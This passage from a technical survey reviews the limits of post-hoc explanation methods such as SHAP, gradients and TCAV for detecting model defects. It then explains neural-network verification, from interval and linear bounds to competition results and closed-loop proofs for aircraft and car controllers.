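Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival. Under the theorem, a value near zero doesn't support that conclusion without further assumptions about the model.

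Gradients do better at detecting whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can do this with perfect sensitivity and specificity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still do no better than guessing, because their attributions also depend on baseline inputs far away. Model B's gradient of 0 is correct in this sense, since its score doesn't change as the signal drops from 1 to 0.99, but the gradient doesn't show what happens at 0.90.

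### Results on trained networks

The theorem concerns only the least favourable model, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think that the problem is not rare in practice. The first is a calculation for a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope 25 to 50 per cent of the time. Somebody who relied on the attribution's sign would therefore often change the input in the wrong direction.

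The other reason comes from experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, proteins and the age of abalone) and three were image collections. For each dataset, the researchers trained 10 networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then tried to tell from the attributions whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the true answers, they moved the feature in 20 steps across a range around its original value and ran the model at each step.

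SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks trained on them were nearly linear. On images, every method was comparable to guessing. This is weaker evidence against the methods than the tabular results, because the image test treated single pixels as features, and few people would try to draw a conclusion from the score of one pixel.

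The 20 runs that supplied the true answers also suggest an alternative, which is to query the model directly. Let ε be the smallest change in output that matters, δ the range over which the feature may vary, and L a limit on how steeply the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries can detect a sensitive feature without false alarms and with

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

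With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For 10 features, such as 10 pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is feasible for many models, but the method would be unworkable for every pixel of an image at once.

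Querying models B and C directly takes very little effort. Both fail on half of all signals between 0.8 and 1, so a test of ten random signals from that range would miss the defect less than once in a thousand tries. But the engineer must first think of weakening the signal. An explanation would be more valuable if it could draw attention to a weakness nobody had thought of.

### Looking for a defect without knowing what it is

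Image models often learn to rely on *spurious signals*, features that predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. Badgeley and colleagues reported in 2019 that a model trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Several studies had used explanations to find such signals, but usually when the researchers already suspected or knew what was there. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would also help someone who did not know what to look for.

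The researchers used three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. In each task, they planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of children before puberty.

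To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they defined a *spurious score* that doesn't use explanations. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and measured how often the model switched to that class. A model that scored above 0.85 counted as "spurious", while a "normal" model scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

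They then compared the explanations of the two kinds of model in three ways:

- The *known spurious signal detection measure* compares a spurious model's explanation of an image containing the signal with the ideal one, which highlights the signal and nothing else. A high value means that the method works for someone who knows where to look.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares spurious and normal models on ordinary images without the signal. A high value means that the spurious model's explanations look normal, so they would not alert anyone.
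- The *false alarm measure* compares the two kinds of model on images that contain the signal. A high value means that a normal model's explanation could make it look defective.

On the scale used to compare heat maps, visual similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. When the signal was the tag, the spurious models' maps scored 0.47 to 0.88 for similarity to the ideal explanation, depending on the task and the method. When the signal was the blurred background, they scored only 0.13 to 0.35. The methods therefore performed poorly on blur even when the images contained it.

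False alarms were also a serious problem. On dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of spurious models had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal explanation, compared with 0.76 for normal models, which ignored the tag. Seeing the tag highlighted therefore didn't help someone tell whether the model used it.

Concept scores produced fewer false alarms. TCAV detected the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user tested for those concepts, but it detected reliance on blur less well. When the user tested only legitimate concepts, such as the regions of the hand radiologists inspect, the spurious models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the normal models. Rankings of influential training examples had a similar limitation. Tagged training images appeared near the top if the user chose a tagged test image, so the user already had to suspect the tag.

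Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The experimenters warned one group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. These were the median ratings:

| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
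|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the spurious model only when they had both the warning and the TCAV scores. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3. With influential examples, the normal model's rating also fell to 3, so the drop is not evidence that participants detected the spurious model. Heat maps and TCAV scores lowered only the spurious model's rating, but 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and a team under pressure could easily deploy a model with that rating.

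### Information that people cannot see

The cause-for-concern scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ from each other. For the tag, most methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. The maps of spurious and normal models therefore looked different even on ordinary images, but that difference may have had nothing to do with the defect.

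Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised the measures on similar grounds and proposed another. They trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a spurious model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 non-spurious models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The *Explainer Divergence Score* is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

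They first checked the measure on artificial explanations. Ideal heat maps scored 0.82 and pure noise scored 0.51. The cause-for-concern measure barely separated the two, scoring them 0.99 and nearly 1.00. They then tested real methods on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image.

| Method | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
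|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

All of these did better than chance. Most surprisingly, on three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could identify a spurious model at least 98 per cent of the time from heat maps of images that did not contain the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps that a person could have used.

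This result and the user study's can both be true if the explanations carry traces of the defect that people don't notice. The classifier also had a large advantage over any practitioner, because it learned from 140 models whose defect the experimenters knew, and every spurious model in the test had the same planted signal. A hospital normally has only one model. Anyone able to build such a collection would already know the signal and could test for it directly. The approach may be more useful for finding a known type of defect across many models, but these experiments used simple shapes, and accuracy varied a good deal between the two datasets.

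### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied how much an explanation adds to what a user already knows about a model. They represent that knowledge as a class of possible functions. The output f(x₀) rules out functions with a different output at x₀, and the explanation also rules out those that would have had a different explanation there. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining class is less complex than the class before the explanation. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well functions in a class can fit random labels.

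If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient is as informative as possible, because only one linear function has that output and gradient at x₀. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient rules out infinitely many functions but is not informative. We can bend the function that best fits some random labels within a tiny region around x₀ until its gradient there has the required value. This doesn't change its outputs at the labelled points, so the functions with the required gradient can still fit random labels just as well.

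Other methods follow the same pattern. Counterfactuals are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative if the function has a known limit on its steepness. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general, except when the trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to give a useful explanation should also disclose how simple or robust the model is, or guarantee that the explanation stays valid throughout a region around the input.

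Suppose a supplier guarantees that braking model A's score never changes by more than 1 per unit of signal. The score at x = 1 is 0.5 above the threshold, so the car will brake for every signal from 1 down to 0.5. Model B's steepest slope is 10, so the same argument guarantees braking only down to 0.95. Both conclusions follow from the output and the limit on slope, without any attribution.

An explanation counts as "informative" if it reduces complexity by any amount, so an informative explanation may still leave the tolerance almost entirely undetermined. The negative results assume a user who knows very little about the model, but a trained network is not an arbitrary differentiable function. Researchers would need to show which properties training reliably produces before users could rely on them.

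### Whether imperfect explanations are worth having

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a more general objection in a 2019 article urging people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argued that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. She also objected that a saliency map shows which parts of an input a network uses but not how it uses them.

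Her argument is strongest against explanations that people use in place of the whole model. An explanation can account for one output exactly without matching the model everywhere. For example, the sum of model B's two contributions at x = 1 is an exact account of its output there. But someone who uses that account to predict other outputs is using it in place of the model, and any difference between the two can then lead to a wrong prediction.

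Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations are approximations but argue that they still help people. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions in chest X-rays. With saliency maps, the radiologists' accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher than with the model's output alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in some other studies, explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine or worsened the combined performance of people and model. Even where explanations help people judge individual outputs, this benefit doesn't establish the conditions under which the model begins to fail.

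In a second experiment they cite, which is more relevant to unseen inputs, Wang and Yin found in 2021 that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which rules out a guarantee across a rich class of models but allows improvement on particular ones. It is still unknown whether people would gain as much from explanations of a large network.

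Hatherley and colleagues also point out that medicine relies on doctors' own explanations even though these are often biased or inaccurate, and they see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. However, patients have other grounds for trusting a doctor, including her training and record. The same paper recommends giving clinicians comparable grounds for trusting a model, such as its reliability, training data, strengths and weaknesses, and the unusual cases it handles badly. Several of these characterise the model in advance, so this defence of explanations relies partly on evidence other than explanations.

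*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends post-hoc explanations as tools for scientific research. Scientists constantly use simplified models that are false in some respects, Oh argues, and an approximate explanation can be valuable if researchers acknowledge its limits and test what it suggests. He focuses mainly on what scientists can learn about the world through a model, rather than on how they can learn the model's limits. He concedes that his argument relies mainly on one case study and doesn't specify how accurate an explanation has to be.

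### From an explanation to a test

In that case study, Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes from sections of human pancreas. Research on the disease has traditionally concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the explanations indicated that the best model relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures. The explanation-guided analysis also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells.

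Klein and colleagues tested this statistically rather than treating it as a finding. They defined quantities they could measure in the tissue, such as the distance from fat cells to islets, and allowed for age, sex and body mass index. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. This result is based on the measurements, so it would stand even if the explanations had misrepresented the model.

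Engineers can treat an explanation of a model's output as a hypothesis to test. If a heat map highlights a hospital tag, the tag may affect the diagnosis. To find out, they can paste the tag onto scans that lack it, run the model again and count how many diagnoses change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to obtain the spurious score. The test is necessary because normal models' heat maps also highlighted the tag. It requires two runs per scan and no access to the model's internals, and its result applies to a whole set of scans instead of one.

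The explanation helps by identifying the tag as something to test, out of the many features that might matter. A counterfactual can suggest testing a combination of changes that no engineer had considered, and a list of influential training examples can point to a mislabelled batch. But an unremarkable explanation doesn't justify skipping any test. The models that depended on a blurred background were as defective as those that depended on a tag, and their heat maps showed little sign of it.

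## Proving a tolerance for every input in a set

Random tests can expose a defect like model B's, but they can't prove that a model works for every input in a set. A verifier tries to prove this. Even a short range of signals contains infinitely many values, so the verifier calculates with the whole set at once instead of running the network on one input at a time.

### The verification problem

A verification task has three parts: a network f, a region R of inputs, and a set U of unacceptable outputs. The claim is

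f(x) is not in U, for every x in R

The verifier can prove the claim, refute it with a counterexample, or stop without an answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof has no such quick check, so its value depends on whether the verifier is correct.

For an image classifier, R usually contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε, and U contains every output that ranks a wrong class first. A proof then shows that the tolerance at that image is at least ε, measured by the largest change in any pixel.

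For model B, let R be the signals from 0.92 to 1.08, which lie within 0.08 of the clean reading, and let U be all scores below 0.5. A proof over R would show that B's tolerance is at least 0.08. The counterfactual search that stopped at 0.88 already showed that the tolerance is below 0.12. Proofs over other regions would narrow the gap between these bounds.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each step of the calculation:

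| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 10·relu(x − 0.85) | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 10·relu(x − 0.95) | 0 | 1.3 |
| Score (the difference) | −0.6 | 2.3 |

The lower bound on the score is 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so this calculation doesn't prove the tolerance. It doesn't show that B fails either, because B's actual scores in this region run from 0.7 to 1. The bound is too low because the calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. The first term is 0.7 only when x = 0.92, and the second is 1.3 only when x = 1.08, so no single signal produces both.

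Smaller regions reduce this error. Suppose we split the region at 0.95. On the left part, the second term is always 0 and the first is at least 0.7, so the score is at least 0.7 and B brakes throughout. On the right part, the first term runs from 1.0 to 2.3 and the second from 0 to 1.3. The lower bound there is now −0.3, which is still too low to prove that B brakes.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps each quantity as an expression in x instead of reducing it to two numbers. On the right part, x is at least 0.95, so both units are active and relu has no effect. The score is

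10(x − 0.85) − 10(x − 0.95) = 1

The x terms cancel, leaving a score of exactly 1. This completes the proof that B brakes for every signal from 0.92 to 1.08.

A unit whose input z can be either negative or positive needs more care, because relu then has a bend and no single line matches it. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the straight line joining the two ends never falls below relu:

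relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Over the original region from 0.92 to 1.08, the second unit's input runs from −0.03 to 0.13, so the line has a slope of 0.8125. Putting it into B's formula gives

score ≥ 10(x − 0.85) − 8.125(x − 0.92) = 1.875x − 1.025

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 0.92, where it equals 0.7. Linear bounds could therefore have proved the claim for the whole region without splitting it. The bounds are exact here because B is simple. In a deep network, every bend that a line replaces adds some error, and later layers can magnify it.

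MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a software tutorial, describes a widely used family of these methods. CROWN computes the bounds layer by layer. α-CROWN tightens them by adjusting the lines, which takes more memory and time. For the line below relu, for example, any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network.

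### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier uses *branch and bound*. It divides the problem into parts, bounds each part separately, and discards the parts it has proved. It then divides the remaining parts again, and repeats this until none are left or it finds a counterexample.

Splitting model B's region at 0.95 worked well because it fixed the state of the second unit, which is inactive below 0.95 and active above it. A verifier can also branch on a unit directly, assuming first that it is active and then that it is inactive. β-CROWN builds these assumptions into the linear bounds. Once every unit's state is fixed, a relu network is linear over the remaining inputs, so a verifier can find its exact minimum there.

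A verifier is *sound* if every claim it proves is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it always proves the claim or finds a counterexample. CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but incomplete, because their bounds can stay too loose to prove a true claim, however long they run. According to MathWorks, β-CROWN is complete for networks whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise linear, such as ReLU.

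"Enough time" can be very long because each unit with an unsettled state can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Dividing the inputs instead is practical for a network with five inputs but not for one that takes an image with thousands. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that verifying neural networks is an NP-complete problem. A method that was fast on every network would lead to fast methods for a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found one.

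A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) consists of small ReLU networks, each built from a random logical formula. A network has an input that violates the specification exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies its formula, so verifying the network also determines whether the formula can be satisfied. Four tools solved all 100 tasks, which shows that a problem can be hard in the worst case while many instances remain manageable.

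How hard a tolerance is to prove also depends on how the network represents its function. For another benchmark, researchers rewrote networks so that they computed the same function but had more units with unsettled states. The tolerances stayed the same but became harder to prove.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the early work on verification used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs, each a score for one possible advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

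These networks suited the first verifiers because engineers could state specifications in terms of the inputs. One property requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. This covers a range of distances, angles and speeds, not just inputs close to one recorded encounter.

The ten properties come from the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 tasks. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per task. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186 tasks, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

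### How well verifiers work in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first. The organisers ranked 13 tools in 2026.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for giving up or running out of time, and −150 for an incorrect result. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so a perfect total was 2,400. These were the top five:

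| Tool | Score | Tasks solved, of 3,373 | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

The penalty for incorrect answers is so large that NeuralSAT finished one benchmark with −3,270 points after giving 963 correct answers and 86 incorrect ones. Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

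The two leading tools each solved more than 90 per cent of the tasks, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Nearly a third of the tasks come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and both tools solved every task in it. On a traffic-sign benchmark, no tool proved a tolerance for any of the 45 tasks, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them.

A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to prove a tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those tasks let only a single pixel vary. It proved 123 of 200 tasks on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easy tasks, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Language models use the same kind of architecture but are far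 larger.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a task, so they reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds one.

On the vision-transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It is hard to tell whether this is a real advance, because the benchmark's designers had removed the cases for which they found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers counted ten of ACT's results as incorrect.

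Another benchmark addresses this by hiding counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result and eight of NeuralSAT's came from that benchmark. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. A count of incorrect results also combines different kinds of faults. Agate had by far the most, with 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

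Rounding is another problem, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers store a limited number of digits. At x = 0.90, for example, Model B's exact score is 0.5, just enough to brake. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 10·relu(0.90 − 0.85) comes out slightly above 0.5 and B brakes, but in 32-bit arithmetic it comes out at about 0.4999995 and B does not. A proof about the exact formula therefore doesn't establish whether B will brake at this input when it runs on a car's computer.

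In earlier years, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly. Relaxing the limits changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original claim while another earned points for a counterexample to the relaxed one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the input through a fixed version of a standard program, and the counterexample counts against other tools' proofs only if the output breaks the specification with no tolerance applied. If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but other tools lose none. This makes the scoring reproducible, although a different computer could still give a different result in the closest cases.

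### Training networks to be provable

Developers can make a network easier to verify through *certified training*. They include a verifier's bounds in the training objective, so the network learns to keep those bounds tight as well as to classify correctly. They report the network's *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within ε alters the answer.

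Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, each checked on 10,000 images with α,β-CROWN. These are the results for the four trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Network | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
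| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 levels. Training for this larger tolerance lowered ordinary accuracy by about 26 percentage points.

Across all six networks, the verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. Those timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing time. The wide network's certified accuracy at 2/255 appears lower than the standard network's, but it would rise to 74.6 per cent if every unsolved task turned out to be provable, so the low figure reflects the verifier's limits as well as the network's.

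When a proof would take too much computation, developers can settle for a statistical guarantee, for example from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. Verifiers can also help explain an output by proving that certain parts of the input are enough to determine it.

### Small pixel changes and real variation

A tolerance of 8 brightness levels per pixel covers sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, but very few of the changes that outdoor conditions cause in an image. Dimming an image by 10 per cent lowers a pixel of brightness 200 by 20 levels. If a camera turns slightly, the edge of a white road marking moves across the image, and some pixels change from dark to bright.

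Raising ε until it covers these changes doesn't work, because the region then also includes images that no camera would produce. With ε at 128/255, the region around any photograph contains a plain grey image. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it can't be right throughout the regions around both a photograph of a pedestrian and one of an empty road, and no useful classifier could pass.

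A better approach is to describe the variation itself. A crude model of fog, for example, blends a clear image with white:

image(t) = (1 − t) × clear image + t × white

As t rises from 0 to 0.3, a black pixel brightens by about 76 levels, but the single number t controls the change in every pixel. An engineer can add this formula to the front of the network as an extra layer and use the verifier to check every t from 0 to 0.3. The resulting proof covers fog that is even across the scene. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so it would need a different formula.

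Camera movement is harder to describe. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition uses detailed 3D scans of rooms to calculate how much each pixel can change as the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, and ordinary vibration would move a robot's camera more than that.

When nobody can write a formula for a variation, researchers can train a network to generate it. One benchmark joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a generator trained to slant them. The verifier varies the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. Six tools solved all 72 tasks. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from those inputs, but not slanted digits it can't produce.

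### Component errors and system failures

Even a perfect description of the images would leave a further gap, because a classifier's mistake need not cause an accident. Suppose the obstacle signal falls by 0.005 for every metre of distance. Model B brakes only at signals of 0.90 or more, so it does not brake until the car is 20 metres from the obstacle. At greater distances, every output violates the specification that it must brake.

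Whether this matters depends on the speed. A car that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres, so it stops with 10 metres to spare. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres and hits the obstacle. The car can also crash when B meets its specification. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the faster car, B brakes immediately, but the car still hits the pedestrian.

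*Closed-loop verification* therefore examines the network together with the machine it controls. It starts from a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and calculates every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. The system is safe over those steps if none of these *reachable sets* includes an unsafe state.

Sasaki and colleagues report on ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for this problem. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network controls a car's cruise control, and the car in front suddenly brakes. The specification requires that, for the next five seconds, the gap between the cars stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. It doesn't specify which accelerations the network should choose. All four tools proved that the specification holds, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

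A benchmark called VerticalCAS shows how much can depend on things outside the network. An aircraft is descending towards another that is 129 to 133 feet below it. Every second, the system advises the pilot whether to climb or descend, and the two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The pilot can follow most advisories with a range of accelerations. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, obtained the same results:

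| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot always chooses the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 | proved safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

When the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with another. The results also give a rough failure envelope for the whole system, which begins at slower descents when the pilot responds badly. Each run modeled the pilot with one fixed habit, so the proofs don't cover a pilot who mixes habits.

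A proof can also depend on the controller's timing. Three tools proved that a network keeps a pendulum within its limits if the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption. A closed-loop certificate has to state such assumptions, because the proof may fail without them.

Closed-loop tools handle much smaller networks than those in VNN-COMP. The controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most 1,000 units and 12 inputs. Repetition makes the problem difficult, because any looseness in one step's bounds enlarges the starting set for the next. Suppose a vehicle is p metres off centre, with p between −1 and 1, and its controller moves it by −0.5p. The new position is 0.5p, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that bounds the position and the movement separately will add the movement's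 range, −0.5 to 0.5, to the position's range, −1 to 1, and get −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true range is about a millimetre either side of the centre, while the tool's is about 58 metres either side.

This is the same loss of a shared input that made the interval bounds fail on model B, and it means a failed closed-loop proof is weak evidence of danger. Training can help here too. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a navigation task, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one that researchers had trained on sets of states.

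### Cameras in the loop

A controller that uses a camera combines all these problems. To verify it, someone has to specify which images the camera could produce in each state. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, that would mean defining every combination of pixels that looks like a runway from a given position.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generator. They studied a controller in the research project known as TaxiNet, which steers a Cessna 208B using a camera on its right wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the error in its heading, and a simple formula converts these into a steering angle. The images come from a flight simulator and have only 8 × 16 grey pixels. The researchers proceeded as follows:

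1. Train a generator on 10,000 simulated images. Given a position, a heading and two extra numbers, it produces an image. The extra numbers account for other differences, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
2. Join the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
3. Divide the possible positions and headings into small cells, and use a verifier to find the range of steering angles in each cell.
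4. Use the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

They proved that, for all images the generator can produce, the aircraft would stay on the runway and move close to the centre within a few seconds. This is far more useful than a tolerance for pixel noise because it concerns the aircraft's path and allows individual estimates to be wrong as long as later steering corrects them.

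The method overestimates the set of states the aircraft can reach, because it bounds the state and the steering separately and then rounds the result up to whole cells. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced both errors. They added the equations of motion to the combined network, so that the verifier could track how the steering depends on the state, and they joined several time steps into one larger network before rounding. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final reachable set was 175 per cent larger than theirs. On an emergency braking system whose images have 24 times as many values, the older method could not prove any starting state safe, but theirs made the analysis possible.

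Neither improvement makes the generator more realistic. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a proof about the generator's images does not guarantee safety in the real world. A poor generator can even make the proof easier, because it may produce too little variety to challenge the controller.

Katz and colleagues therefore measure how much the generator leaves out. For each training image, they use a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce, and they report the distribution of distances between the two. A large distance means the proof doesn't cover that training image. But this method can only find omissions among the images they collected, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway.

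## Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can also prove that an explanation is true if the explanation makes a definite claim about other inputs. Attributions make no such claim, but an *abductive explanation* does. It is a set of input features whose values guarantee the model's output even if the other features change within a stated range. For a refused loan, the explanation might be income and existing debt, meaning that no change to the rest of the form within that range would have led to approval. Researchers have studied these explanations since 2018, according to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023).

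### Checking an explanation

Let x₀ be the input, R the set of all inputs within the stated range, and E a set of features. For a classifier f, E explains the output f(x₀) if

f(x) = f(x₀), for every x in R that agrees with x₀ on all the features in E

In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), each feature outside E can take any value in its range. With images, researchers usually let each pixel outside E change by at most ε and call the result a *robust explanation*. In both cases, checking E is the verification task from the previous section on a region where the features in E stay fixed, so the same verifier can prove tolerances and check explanations.

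If E is empty, every feature can vary, and the claim is then that the tolerance is at least ε. A robust explanation therefore contains features only when ε is larger than the tolerance. For example, the camera-and-radar model computes the score 0.2c + 0.1r + 0.6cr and brakes when it is 0.5 or more. On a clear reading, both signals are 1.

- If each signal can fall to 0.7, the lowest score is 0.504. The car always brakes, and the explanation is empty.
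- If each can fall to 0.6, the lowest score is 0.396. Holding either signal at 1 keeps the score at 0.58 or more, so {camera} and {radar} are both explanations.
- If each can fall to 0, neither signal is enough alone, and the explanation is {camera, radar}.

The last result rules out the mistaken inference from Shapley values that the car would still brake without radar. Abductive explanations also distinguish braking models A and C, which had identical attributions. If the signal can vary by 0.2, A's explanation is empty, but C's must include the signal.

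### Finding an explanation by deletion

The complete set of features is always an explanation, because holding all of them fixed leaves only the original input. The deletion algorithm starts with this set and removes what it can. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe it in these steps:

1. Put every feature in the explanation.
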